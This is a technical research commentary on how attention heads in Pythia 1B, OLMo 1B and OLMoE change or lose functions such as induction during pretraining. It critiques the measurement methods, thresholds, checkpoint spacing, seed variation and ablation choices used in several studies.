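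It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. In some two-layer models with feed-forward networks, copying faded and later returned. The change in the original model was turnover on the training task, but the model also forgot how to use new labels.

In Pythia 1B, L15·H7 declined as L13·H7 rose. This looks like competition, but L13·H7 could also have taken over a function that L15·H7 was losing for some other reason. If L15·H7 declined just as much in a run where no other head could take over, competition would be the wrong explanation.

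### The spread of attention sinks

Many heads become attention sinks during pretraining, including the three induction heads in Pythia 1B that lost their induction function. Xu classifies a head as a sink if attention to the first token is its strongest pattern, with a selectivity of at least 30.

| Model | At least three induction heads | Share of heads in the sink class |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 11% at 6 billion, 46% at 80 billion, 58% at 300 billion |
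| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 0% at 52 billion, 7% at 117 billion, 70% at 264 billion, 81% at 1,350 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion (first checkpoint) | 4% at 20 billion, 42% at 104 billion, 51% at 419 billion, 76% at 5,117 billion |

In OLMo, induction heads form long before sinks become common, so the two changes can't be a single event. Xu describes the increase in sinks as a sharp transition in OLMo and as gradual in Pythia and OLMoE. This contrast depends on plotting tokens on a logarithmic scale, since the average rates per token are similar. OLMo's share rose by 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens between 117 and 264 billion tokens, compared with 0.48 for Pythia between 6 and 80 billion and 0.46 for OLMoE between 20 and 104 billion. OLMo's sinks may have formed in a short burst between the two checkpoints, but these figures show only that they formed later than in the other two models.

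Once a head becomes a sink, it seems to remain one. Xu reports that the number of heads passing the sink screen grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, 11 to 202 in OLMo and 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and that none dropped out at any threshold. Some of the preprint's other figures are harder to reconcile with this. All 16 heads in layer 11 of OLMo are in the sink class at 264 billion tokens, but only 15 are at the end of training. The other head may still attend heavily to the first token but have an even stronger pattern of another kind. Xu also dates OLMo's first sink to 10 billion tokens, yet counts none in any layer at 52 billion.

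Attention sinks could displace a head's function. Attention that goes to the first token is no longer available for other tokens. If training changed the first token's key so that it matched the queries of many heads, those heads could lose their old attention patterns even though those patterns were still useful.

Alternatively, a head could lose its function before it becomes an attention sink. Once another head does the same job, there is less training pressure to maintain the first head's pattern. Its attention may then settle on the first token, and the sink would be a sign that the head had already lost its function.

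A head can also attend to the first token without losing its function, as L4·H4 in Pythia 1B does. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) identifies a head in Llama 2 7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text, where it acts as a sink, but active on text from GitHub. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that removing such a head does not affect the loss on text where it is dormant.

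OLMo also gives some reason to doubt displacement. It has the largest share of sinks, but its first and last sets of induction heads show no loss. It has so few induction heads, however, that this could be chance. Displacement also can't explain why a head in the first two layers loses its function, because none of the three models has a sink in those layers at any sampled checkpoint.

In Pythia 1B, the share of sinks rises from 11% to 46% between 6 and 80 billion tokens. L13·H7 overtakes L15·H7 in the same period, and function-vector heads appear in the Pythia models at about 34 billion tokens. The timing doesn't show whether any of these changes contributes to the others or whether something else drives them all.

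Checkpoints saved closer together could show that the sink didn't displace a head's function, if removing the head stopped mattering before its attention moved to the first token. The opposite order would be ambiguous, because training may switch off a redundant head by moving its attention to the first token. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* found that in OLMo-7B, the sinks and the small value vectors at the first token formed together, and concluded that they reinforce each other. Researchers would therefore need to track the head's values and output as well as its attention.

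### Interventions that would separate the explanations

These explanations can be true at the same time. In Singh and colleagues' model, two strategies share layer 2 and compete for layer 1. In a language model, a head might become an attention sink after another head takes over its function, while a head that is useful to a later mechanism might be repurposed. But for any particular head, the explanations predict different results from interventions during training. Agreement in Pythia 1B would be a good test case.

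| Change to training | If the early circuit is a scaffold | If heads compete | If sinks displace functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable L15·H7 and L15·H2 from the start | L13·H7 takes over later or not at all | L13·H7 takes over as early or earlier | L13·H7 takes over as early or earlier |
| Disable L13·H7 before it takes over | no clear prediction | L15·H7 keeps its function | L15·H7 still loses its function |
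| Let attention weights sum to less than 1, so that idle heads need no sink | no clear prediction | L15·H7 still loses its function | L15·H7 keeps its function |

The last column assumes that L15·H7 became a sink, which researchers would have to check first. In the second experiment, they would also have to disable any other head that began to replace L13·H7, or that head could compete with L13·H7 instead.

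For that experiment, one could resume training from Pythia's public checkpoint at step 5,000 rather than start from scratch, and stop at step 18,000, by which time L13·H7 had become the leading head. This would take about 27 billion tokens, fewer than Şahin and colleagues used for each of their main models.

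## Whether mixture-of-experts models have more turnover

The experiments proposed above concern Pythia 1B, a dense model. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts could also cause turnover, but only indirectly, since the attention heads aren't split into experts. If training changes which experts process a token, later heads receive a different input for it, and another head may become better suited to a given function. Turnover could also be lower than in a dense model, since the extra feed-forward capacity might reduce the need for heads to change function.

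"More turnover" could mean that a larger share of heads lose an attention pattern, or that a larger share stop mattering for a behaviour the model keeps. Xu claims that mixture-of-experts models have more turnover in the first sense, based on one such model, OLMoE, and two dense models.

### Self-attending and previous-token heads

Induction heads don't support the claim, because Pythia 1B and OLMoE each lost three of their five early ones. Even if OLMoE had lost all five, the difference could easily have been due to chance, because eight losses falling at random among the two models' ten early heads would split at least that unevenly 44% of the time. Choosing a model with more heads wouldn't help much, since *Spectral Probe-Circuits* finds only 11 induction heads among the 384 heads of Pythia 410M.

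Xu's claim therefore rests on two larger classes, previous-token heads and self-attending heads, which attend to the current token itself. At a threshold of 50, OLMoE has 37 self-attending heads early and 44 at the end. Of the early ones, 22 drop out, and 29 others join, so 15 heads are in both sets, a Jaccard overlap of 15/66, or 0.23. Random sets of these sizes would share about six heads. Depending on the threshold, between 9 and 30 self-attending heads drop out. OLMoE's previous-token heads also turn over, but less. In the two dense models, fewer than ten heads drop out of either class at any threshold.

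This difference may partly reflect how many early heads each model had, since a model can't lose more than that. For induction, Xu takes the early set from the first checkpoint at which any head passes the screen. If he used the same rule here, OLMoE's early set is large partly because its public checkpoints start at 20 billion tokens, when many heads already attend to themselves. The dense models have earlier checkpoints, so their early sets may contain only a few heads. OLMo, for instance, doesn't reach 30 self-attending heads until 52 billion tokens, even at a lower threshold of 30. Xu doesn't report the size of the dense models' early sets, so we can't calculate what share of them dropped out. In OLMoE the share is 22/37, or 59%, about the same as for induction heads in both OLMoE and Pythia.

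Xu's existing data could largely settle this. All three models have a sampled checkpoint between 20 and 23 billion tokens and another between 264 and 419 billion. Comparing the share of heads each model loses between those two checkpoints would remove most of the difference in starting point and training length.

Turnover, as used here, requires a behaviour that the model keeps, and nobody has tied these self-attending heads to a behaviour. Even a higher share in OLMoE therefore wouldn't establish turnover. Xu doesn't ablate the 22 heads that dropped out or report where they attend afterwards.

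### Sorting the heads by destination

In Xu's ablations, OLMoE's decaying induction heads still mattered as a group at the end of training, while Pythia's did not. This apparent difference between the architectures disappears when the heads are sorted by what they became. Those that became attention sinks hardly mattered in either model, and only OLMoE had any that became duplicate-token heads.

This doesn't rule out an effect of architecture. If expert layers make a decaying head more likely to become a duplicate-token head, they also make it more likely to stay important. Grouping the heads by what they become would hide that effect. But each model has only three decaying heads, so the difference between the models in what those heads become could easily be due to chance.

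### Different training data

Xu compares Pythia with OLMo to isolate the effect of the training data. He then compares OLMo with OLMoE to isolate the effect of the experts, on the grounds that both were trained on DCLM, a collection of filtered web text.

The *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), contradicts this. It lists the training data as version 1.7 of Dolma, AI2's own collection, with a higher-quality subset of it at the end. OLMoE did train mostly on DCLM, whose main web collection supplies 3,860 billion of the 4,060 billion tokens (95%) in the mix that Muennighoff and colleagues describe. The rest is code, scientific papers, mathematics and Wikipedia, partly taken from Dolma 1.7. Both models trained on a lot of web text, but it came from different collections with different filtering. Muennighoff and colleagues list the training dataset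 among the differences between OLMoE and the OLMo models.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | dense | dense | 64 experts, 8 used per token |
| Training data | The Pile | Dolma 1.7 | 95% DCLM web text |
| Training tokens | 0.3 trillion | 3.05 trillion | 5.1 trillion |
| Attention heads | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Earliest checkpoint | 2 million tokens | 2 billion | 20 billion |
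| Training runs examined | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any of these differences could affect how many heads drop out. OLMoE was trained on about 17 times as many tokens as Pythia but lost the same number of early induction heads.

OLMoE also uses QK-Norm in its attention heads, which rescales the queries and keys before the head compares them. Muennighoff and colleagues mention this as a difference from the usual dense design. QK-Norm is unrelated to routing, but it changes how attention scores can grow during training, so it's at least as plausible a cause of changing attention patterns as the experts are.

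It's also unclear whether Xu's late set of OLMoE heads comes from before or after annealing, the last phase of training, in which the learning rate falls to zero. AI2's *OLMoE 1B 7B 0924* (2024) explains that the released model comes from annealing the step 1,200,000 checkpoint for 23,842 steps. Xu's last checkpoint has the annealed model's step number, 1,223,842, but its token count, 5,117 billion, matches step 1,220,000.

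### Early stability in *Deconstructing Pre-training*

By contrast, a study of factual recall seems to show less turnover in a mixture-of-experts model. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total number of parameters, and found that the important components settle early in OLMoE but keep changing in OLMo-7B.

They used 906 pairs of a subject and an answer, in prompts like "The capital of France is the city of". Their unit is smaller than a head. An attention "neuron" is one column of a head's output matrix together with the number that scales it, so each head in these models has 128 of them. The importance of a neuron v is

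I(v) = log p(w | x + output of v) − log p(w | x)

where w is the right answer and x is the residual stream. For a neuron inside an expert, the output includes the router's weight for that expert. The score credits a neuron for making the answer more likely when its output is added. It may miss one that helps only by preparing information for later heads, as previous-token heads do.

At each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the largest scores, positive or negative, and calculated the Jaccard overlap with the top 1% at the next checkpoint. They also masked the heads with the highest scores and measured how often the right answer remained among the model's top ten predictions.

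| Measure | OLMo-7B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of top attention neurons, early peak | 24.6% at about step 70,000 | 44.9% at step 100,000 |
| Overlap of top attention neurons, later | 15.1% at step 600,000 | 33.4% at step 200,000, 57.7% at step 1,200,000 |
| Correlation of attention layers' importance between checkpoints | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Average drop from masking the top head | 16.46% | 0.06% |
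| Average drop from masking the top ten heads | 50.43% | 9.44% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that OLMoE spreads its knowledge over many components, while OLMo-7B depends on a few that keep changing. The number of heads can't explain the difference, since ten heads are 4% of OLMoE's 256 but only 1% of OLMo-7B's 1,024.

There are other possible explanations. If the importance score picks out the wrong heads in OLMoE, masking them will do little harm however concentrated the knowledge is. Masking random heads would help to check this, but the article reports no such control. The measure of success is also lenient, since an answer can fall from first to ninth place without affecting the result. A model that is more confident to begin with will therefore look more robust.

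The two models also differ in ways other than the use of experts. OLMo-7B has twice as many layers and uses about five times as many parameters per token. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the training data differ too. They write that they control for this "where applicable", but don't describe how.

### Early stability alongside changing heads

OLMoE could stabilize early in this sense and still lose many of its self-attending heads, because Wang and colleagues measure how much a component contributes to factual answers, while Xu measures where a head attends on random tokens. A head that never contributed to factual answers could stop attending to its own position, and the change would show up only in Xu's measurement.

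The timing also allows for both. Wang and colleagues consider OLMoE's profile settled by step 100,000, or about 420 billion tokens. That is early in OLMoE's training but more tokens than Pythia's entire training run. Xu's comparison starts at 20 billion tokens, so many of the 22 heads may have dropped out before OLMoE settled. Some heads certainly changed later, since OLMoE's complete final set of induction heads first appears at about 1.7 trillion tokens.

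"Stable" is also relative to OLMo-7B. Between steps 100,000 and 300,000, the overlap of OLMoE's top attention neurons is 26.7%. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that about a quarter of the neurons were preserved, but a Jaccard overlap J between two sets of equal size corresponds to a shared fraction of

2J / (1 + J) = 0.534 / 1.267 ≈ 0.42

Of the top neurons, 42% stayed in the top group, far more than expected by chance, but the other 58% left it after the model had supposedly settled.

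The results for OLMo-7B similarly depend on the unit measured. Hakimi and colleagues label heads by role and find that 95% of the model's general heads keep that role from one checkpoint to the next, although the checkpoints they compare are much closer together. A head can keep its role while the most important of its 128 neurons change.

The neurons inside OLMoE's experts are another example. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored each neuron by the size of its contribution, including the router's weight, and added up the scores within each expert. Between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints, the median rank correlation of these scores was 0.990 for experts and 0.939 for neurons. Some of this gap is expected, because adding up the scores of a thousand neurons averages out noise. But the changes accumulate, and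 between OLMoE's first and last pretraining checkpoints the correlation for neurons was only 0.337.

Changes in routing don't account for all of this. Zhou and colleagues selected 240 transitions between checkpoints in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. On separate text, 209 of the 240 met both conditions again.

This study didn't examine attention heads. It does show that the neurons that write most to the residual stream can change while the router keeps choosing the same experts, so stable routing doesn't guarantee stable inputs for the heads. Whether heads change in response is unknown. Zhou and colleagues also tracked only mixture-of-experts models, so their results don't show whether a dense model's neurons would have changed any less.

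### The missing comparison

To isolate the effect of experts, researchers need a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model that are otherwise identical. Muennighoff and colleagues trained such a pair while designing OLMoE. Both models use 1.3 billion parameters per token, and the dense model's feed-forward layers have a width of 8,192, which equals the combined width of eight active experts at 1,024 each. They trained both models for 130 billion tokens with the same configuration, apart from changes related to the experts. They compared the models' prediction error, benchmark scores and training speed, but didn't examine their attention heads.

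Applying Xu's screen and ablations to a pair like this would be a much better test than comparing OLMo with OLMoE. It would need checkpoints from the start of training and several runs of each design, because a difference between two single runs could come from their random starting weights. In Pythia 1B, 130 billion tokens would have been enough to show the complete final set of induction heads and the change of leading head in subject-verb agreement. A run of that length would miss changes as late as those in OLMoE at 1.7 trillion tokens.

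Researchers would also have to decide which checkpoints to compare. The mixture-of-experts model reached the dense model's final performance with about a third of the tokens, so at equal token counts it might show more turnover only because it is further along in learning. Comparing the models at equal prediction error as well would show whether that is the reason.

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained models with 8, 32 and 64 experts per layer, keeping the total and active number of parameters constant. Comparing turnover among these models would provide a further check. If dividing the feed-forward layers into experts makes heads change function, turnover might well differ among them, and neither the training data nor QK-Norm could explain the difference.

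## How thresholds, checkpoint spacing and seeds affect measured turnover

Even between two closely matched models, measured turnover depends on the screen's threshold, which checkpoints researchers compare, and the training run. A head can cross the threshold when it has hardly changed, and researchers can miss a large change if the checkpoints are far apart.

### Heads near the threshold

Suppose three heads have the following induction selectivities at five checkpoints, and the threshold is 50. The numbers are invented.

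| Head | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 118 | 121 | 119 | 122 |
| Y | 80 | 82 | 79 | 81 | 80 |
| Z | 52 | 48 | 51 | 49 | 52 |

Z leaves the circuit twice and rejoins it twice, so the overlap between neighbouring checkpoints is always 2/3. But on sequences of 256 tokens, Z's attention to B would vary only between about 15.8% and 16.9%. With a threshold of 40 or 60, the circuit wouldn't change.

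The selectivity of L7·H15 in OLMoE fell from 165 to 3. Any threshold between those two values would count it as a lost head, so the choice of threshold can't explain this loss.

L5·H7 in Pythia 1B is a less clear case. Its selectivity started at 164, close to that of L4·H4, and Xu writes that it "decays to the screen threshold". At a selectivity near 50, the head would still give about 16% of its attention to B, so at least one of Pythia's three retired heads seems to have kept a weaker form of the induction pattern. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports three heads with selectivities between 30 and 50 in the finished model and says they probably combine induction with attention to the first token. L5·H7 may well be one of them.

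Many of the role switches that Hakimi and colleagues report in factual recall could come from heads whose share of the tokens moves slightly above and below the 10% cut-offs, but this doesn't explain why the number of heads with any role nearly quadrupled. Measuring how much of the switching is real would require each head's share at every checkpoint, not just its label.

### One head in a small circuit

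In a circuit of three heads, replacing one takes the overlap from 1 to 2/4, or 0.5. If one of k heads is new, the overlap is

(k − 1) / (k + 1)

which gives 0.67 for five heads and 0.96 for fifty. Two sets of three heads can only have an overlap of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.

Each of Xu's three models has a head close to the threshold. The next table uses the likely head counts from the earlier comparison to show how the results would change if that head fell on the other side.

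| Model | Borderline head | Reported overlap | Overlap if it fell on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | L5·H7, near 50 at the end | 2/6 = 0.33 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| OLMo 1B | L12·H8, 56 at the end | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| OLMoE | L10·H2, 59 at formation | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100 and found that the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5, so the low overlap isn't specific to a threshold of 50. The two ends of that range differ by only one head, because in a three-head circuit an overlap of 0.5 means one head was replaced and 0.2 means two were.

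### What supports a threshold of 50

The induction selectivity threshold of 50 comes from an ablation in Pythia 410M. With every head at or above that value zeroed, the model got none of the test sequences right, so Xu used the same threshold for the larger models and checked it there afterwards. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports how far accuracy fell when Xu removed all heads above various thresholds.

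| Model | Threshold | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 50 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% |
| Pythia 1B | 30 | 6 | 4.05% | 0.05% |
| Pythia 1B | 10 | 11 | 4.05% | 0% |
| OLMo 1B | 100 | 2 | 1.00% | 0.05% |
| OLMoE | 30 or 50 | 4 | 4.80% | 0% |

In OLMoE, the selectivity threshold of 50 falls in a gap, since no head in the finished model has a selectivity between 30 and 50. In Pythia, the threshold divides a group of heads that seem to contribute a little. OLMo's result provides almost no evidence about L12·H8, which joined late, because removing the other two heads already leaves only one correct sequence out of 2,000. All these checks use finished models, so it's unknown whether a threshold of 50 captures the same share of the circuit when it first forms.

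Xu also calibrated the screen against random targets. He measured each head's selectivity for a randomly chosen position instead of B, and repeated this 500 times at each of five checkpoints of Pythia 1B. The results form a null distribution of the selectivities that arise when the target is unrelated to induction.

| Training step | 99th percentile of the null | Maximum of the null | Highest real induction selectivity | Heads above the 99th percentile |
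|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7.3 | 125.5 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256.2 | 177.6 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74.2 | 192.4 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 767.5 | 152.0 | 43 |
| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482.3 | 181.6 | 33 |

The 99th percentile stays between 1.45 and 2.08, so rising background noise can't explain why heads cross the threshold. This is a good reason to use the same threshold throughout training. A selectivity of 50 is at least 24 times the 99th percentile, so a head that reaches it is very unlikely to have done so by chance.

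But the calibration supports any threshold above about 2, and at that level Pythia has 33 induction heads at the end of training instead of three. The calibration therefore doesn't show that a head with a selectivity of 45 is outside the circuit, or that a head that falls from 55 to 45 has left it.

The maximum ranges from about 7 to 767, and at three of the five checkpoints it exceeds the selectivity of the strongest real induction head. Xu attributes these extremes to heads that concentrate attention on one position, which the random target occasionally hits. A selectivity of 767 corresponds to about 75% of a head's attention. Such a head would pass the real induction screen only if B usually happened to be at the position the head already attended to, so the extremes don't undermine the screen much, but they make the maximum useless as a basis for a threshold.

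The null also doesn't measure how much a real head's selectivity varies when the head itself stays the same. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* includes a test that gives some idea of this variation for other kinds of head. In a finished 124-million-parameter GPT-2, Xu classified 14 heads as self-attending and nine as previous-token heads at the last position of the sequence, then checked four earlier positions. Only 11 of the self-attending heads and seven of the previous-token heads kept their class at every position, so five of the 23 labels changed without any training in between. Similar instability may account for some of the 22 self-attending heads that OLMoE appears to lose, though 22 out of 37 is a much larger share than five out of 23.

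A simple safeguard is to use two thresholds, so that a head joins the circuit only above, say, 60 and leaves only below 40. Z would then never join, and L7·H15 would still leave. Measuring selectivity on several batches of sequences would also show how much of a small change is noise.

### What happens between checkpoints

Xu's sample of Pythia 1B checkpoints jumps from 80 billion tokens to the end of training at 300 billion, omitting the 104 public checkpoints in between. A head could join the induction circuit at 100 billion tokens and leave at 250 billion, or leave and return, without the data showing it. Wide spacing therefore leads to undercounting turnover, while heads that hover near the threshold lead to overcounting. Adding checkpoints reduces the undercounting but gives heads like Z more chances to cross the threshold.

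Spacing also limits what we can say about the order of events. Xu concludes that in OLMo and OLMoE, induction circuits form 10 to 20 times earlier, in tokens, than the point at which half of all heads are attention sinks. In OLMo, the count of induction heads reaches three somewhere between 10 and 23 billion tokens, and sinks reach 50% somewhere between 117 and 264 billion. The ratio could be anywhere from

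117 / 23 ≈ 5 to 264 / 10 ≈ 26

In OLMoE the ratio is at least 104/20, or about 5, with no upper limit, because the induction heads already exist at the first public checkpoint. The order is clear in both models, but the size of the gap is uncertain. In Pythia the order is uncertain too, because the first three induction heads and the first substantial group of sinks both appear at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint, and the previous checkpoint is at 1.1 billion.

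The preprint's text gives ten checkpoints per model, but its table lists nine each for Pythia and OLMo and eight for OLMoE. The series for Pythia's L4·H4 has ten points, one of which is missing from the table. The text also mentions an OLMoE checkpoint at step 600,000 that isn't in the table. The missing Pythia checkpoint comes long before any induction heads form, so it doesn't affect their turnover, but the OLMoE checkpoint could help to date changes in that model.

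A more serious problem is that Xu's dates for the first induction heads conflict in both Pythia and OLMo. He reports that Pythia's circuit forms at about 6 billion tokens, but by his recall figures, a third of its final heads already pass at 0.5 billion. In the calibration data, one head already has an induction selectivity of 125 at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens).

The choice of first checkpoint can determine whether a model appears to lose heads at all. Suppose only one head, a lasting one, passed the threshold at 0.5 billion tokens in Pythia, and Xu had started there. The overlap between the early set and the three final heads would be 1/3, the same as the published figure, but no early head would have dropped out. The three decaying heads would have passed the threshold and fallen back below it between the two checkpoints, so neither set would include them.

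### Repeated training runs

The random seed sets a model's starting weights and often the order of its training data. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times with different seeds, and in each run a different group of heads seemed to retrieve a secret code. The training data was simple stories with inserted lines that gave the code and later prompted the model for it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* identifies these heads by how varied their output becomes. In one run they were four heads in layer 0, and removing them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%. In the other five runs they were in layers 5 to 7.

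Removing the four heads with the same index numbers from a second run also lowered its accuracy, from 53% to 25%, and Xu concludes that both runs use these heads. I'm cautious about this conclusion because heads with the same number in different runs need not have the same function. The randomly chosen heads removed for comparison in the second run came only from layers 6 and 7, so removing any four heads from layer 0 might have done as much harm.

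A claim that a particular head decays therefore applies only to one run. The frequency of decay and the kinds of fate heads have may be similar across runs, but testing this requires many runs. The leading head for subject-verb agreement changed in six of Yao and colleagues' ten runs of Pythia 410M. If those runs are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 26% to 88%. A single run of each of Xu's three models can show that a fate is possible, but it provides little evidence of how common that fate is.

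Bali and colleagues studied 26 model designs with two to 12 layers, retraining most of them 50 times and the two 12-layer designs five times. Letting heads match across layers as well as within them raised the scores only slightly, so the middle layers, where scores were lowest, do develop different attention patterns in different runs.

The size of the difference depends on the test and the training method. Longer prompts, up to 50 tokens, lowered the match sharply. Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient update, made the heads of the deeper models more alike across runs but barely changed the models' prediction error. Bali and colleagues also found the residual stream more stable than the heads, but they used a different similarity score for each, so the comparison is rather loose.

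These results concern finished models, so they don't show whether some runs have more turnover than others. The two-, four- and eight-layer models also trained on only 2 billion tokens, which is about when Pythia's induction heads first appear. Differences between runs could grow or shrink with more training.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, followed previous-token heads during training in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He ran 16 checkpoints of each model on ten English stories and scored every head by

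R = average over i of attention(token i → token i − 1)

He then took the highest score in the model at each checkpoint. This score began to rise steeply between steps 512 and 2,000 in all four sizes. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier and the score reached higher values. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and the curves of models of different sizes correlated at 0.95.

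The heads' locations were much less regular across seeds than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott concludes that only the timing of these heads is systematic.

The 0.99 correlation doesn't show that the same head kept the function within a run. If L3·H1 stopped attending to the previous token and L4·H2 started, the highest score could stay the same. Most of the checkpoints also come from the first 1,000 steps, when every curve starts low and then rises, which raises the correlation. Trott measured only attention, so it is unknown whether these heads helped the models' predictions. Tracking which head has the highest score at each checkpoint could still reveal turnover in his data.

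### Measures that need no named pattern

A screen detects only the patterns its designer thought of. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) avoided this limit by measuring how precisely training has to set a head's weights for the model to keep its current loss.

Hold the rest of the model fixed and let only the head's weights vary. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby settings that change the loss by less than t. The refined local learning coefficient is

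λ = −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)], as t approaches 0

Halving t, the allowed change in loss, divides the volume of acceptable settings by 2 to the power λ. For a single weight v whose loss is v², the volume is proportional to √t, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is v⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A head with a high λ therefore stores more information that the model's predictions depend on.

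No one can compute this volume directly for a transformer. Wang and colleagues instead sample many nearby settings of the head's weights, favouring those with low loss, and calculate

estimate = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − current loss)

where n is the number of text samples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. An extra term keeps the samples close to the current weights.

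They tracked this estimate for every head in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. An algorithm with no information about where any head attended grouped the curves by shape. Its groups matched the head types that the researchers had identified separately, such as previous-token heads and induction heads.

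Calculating the loss on a particular kind of text shows what a head specialises in. The model's two induction heads had almost the same estimate on general text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on program code. The examples harmed most by removing that head contained more punctuation and special characters. A screen on random tokens would put both heads in the same class.

The measure can also show that a head had a different function before it passed any screen. Wang and colleagues applied it to text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can learn common short sequences of tokens but not induction. The estimates on this text started to fall behind those on ordinary text around the stage when previous-token heads developed. Some of the heads with the largest relative declines had helped predict simple sequences at step 8,500 and ended up as induction, previous-token or current-token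 heads. An induction screen would record the ones that became induction heads only as heads that appeared late, although they may have given up an earlier function.

Xu's participation ratio doesn't need a named pattern either, but it stays the same if all of a head's outputs are multiplied by 0.01, so it can't distinguish an active head from one whose outputs are close to zero. Xu also reports that the ratio rises in heads that later decay, then falls as they lose the induction pattern, so an early rise doesn't identify the heads that will last.

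The theory behind the learning coefficient estimate assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues say they have reason to believe that the estimates rank the heads correctly, but they don't claim that the values are accurate. A falling curve also doesn't show what happened to a head, because a head could need less precise weights after losing its function or after replacing many memorised sequences with one simple rule. In OLMoE, estimates on repeated text could show whether predictions still depend on the weights of L6·H1 after its attention moves away from B, and at which checkpoints that dependence changes.

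## What ablation and patching can show about a head's fate

Ablation and patching can test whether a model still uses a head that has changed, but the result depends on what researchers replace the head's output with, which other heads they compare it with, and how they score the behaviour. A poor choice can make a head seem unused when the model still relies on it, or important when it doesn't.

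### What to put in place of the output

Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* that researchers haven't agreed on a standard replacement for an ablated component's output. They propose using the constant that minimizes the model's average loss.

| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | also removes any constant part that later layers rely on |
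| Mean | the head's average output over a set of texts | keeps whatever the head writes on all those texts |
| Resample | the head's output on another input | adds information from the wrong input |
| Noise | the original output plus random noise | can produce outputs that never occur in normal use |
| Optimal | the constant that gives the lowest average loss | may understate what the head normally does |

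Zeroing is especially misleading for attention sinks. Suppose a sink head adds nearly the same vector at every position, with a length of 2 and variations of about 0.1. The vector carries almost no information about the text, but the later layers were trained with it present and may depend on it as a fixed offset. Zeroing the head shifts the residual stream by about 2 at every position, while mean ablation shifts it by only about 0.1. If only zeroing harms the model, the model was relying on the constant offset rather than on information about the text in the head's output. Many sinks have a tiny value vector at the first token, and zeroing these heads is fairly safe.

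Zeroing a head can also amplify what the other components wrote to the residual stream. Before the model computes its prediction, a step called LayerNorm divides the final vector by its overall size, so shrinking that vector makes the other contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated L11·H2 in Pythia 160M and examined the 2% of tokens where the head gave the right answer the most direct support. Zeroing the head shrank the final vector on all of these tokens, while mean ablation did so on 98.75% and resampling on 90.66%. Zeroing another head in the same model sometimes raised the right token's score even though the head had been supporting it. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

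Xu zeroed both the decaying heads and the random heads used for comparison, so some of this damage should cancel out. But about three-quarters of OLMoE's heads end up as sinks. If zeroing sinks does unrelated damage, the random heads will look more important than they are, and a decaying head that still contributes may not stand out from them.

The result of mean ablation depends on the texts used to compute the average. Replacing a head's output with its average over induction sequences preserves anything the head writes on all of them, such as a general signal that the text contains a repetition, while using an average over ordinary text would remove most of that signal.

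The choice of ablation can decide whether a circuit seems to exist. The LessWrong post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a one-head circuit on A B … A sequences that seemed to exist under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. The post also cites Li and Janson for a three- to tenfold disagreement between ablation methods on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Optimal ablation replaces a head's output with the constant that minimizes average loss, so on the data used to fit that constant, it can't raise the loss more than zero or mean ablation does. If it still raises the loss substantially, the model must have been using something in the head's output that varied with the input.

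### What four to eight random controls can support

With only four random draws, the standard deviation behind Xu's z-scores is itself very uncertain. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, at 95% confidence. A large z-score is therefore more likely to arise by chance than a standard normal table suggests. With n draws, a head does significantly more harm than random heads at the 5% level if

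z < −t · √(1 + 1/n)

where t is the 95th percentile of Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Random draws | z needed, if effects are normal | Chance that an ordinary head does the most harm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.63 | 20% |
| 8 | −2.01 | 11% |
| 19 | −1.78 | 5% |
| 99 | −1.67 | 1% |

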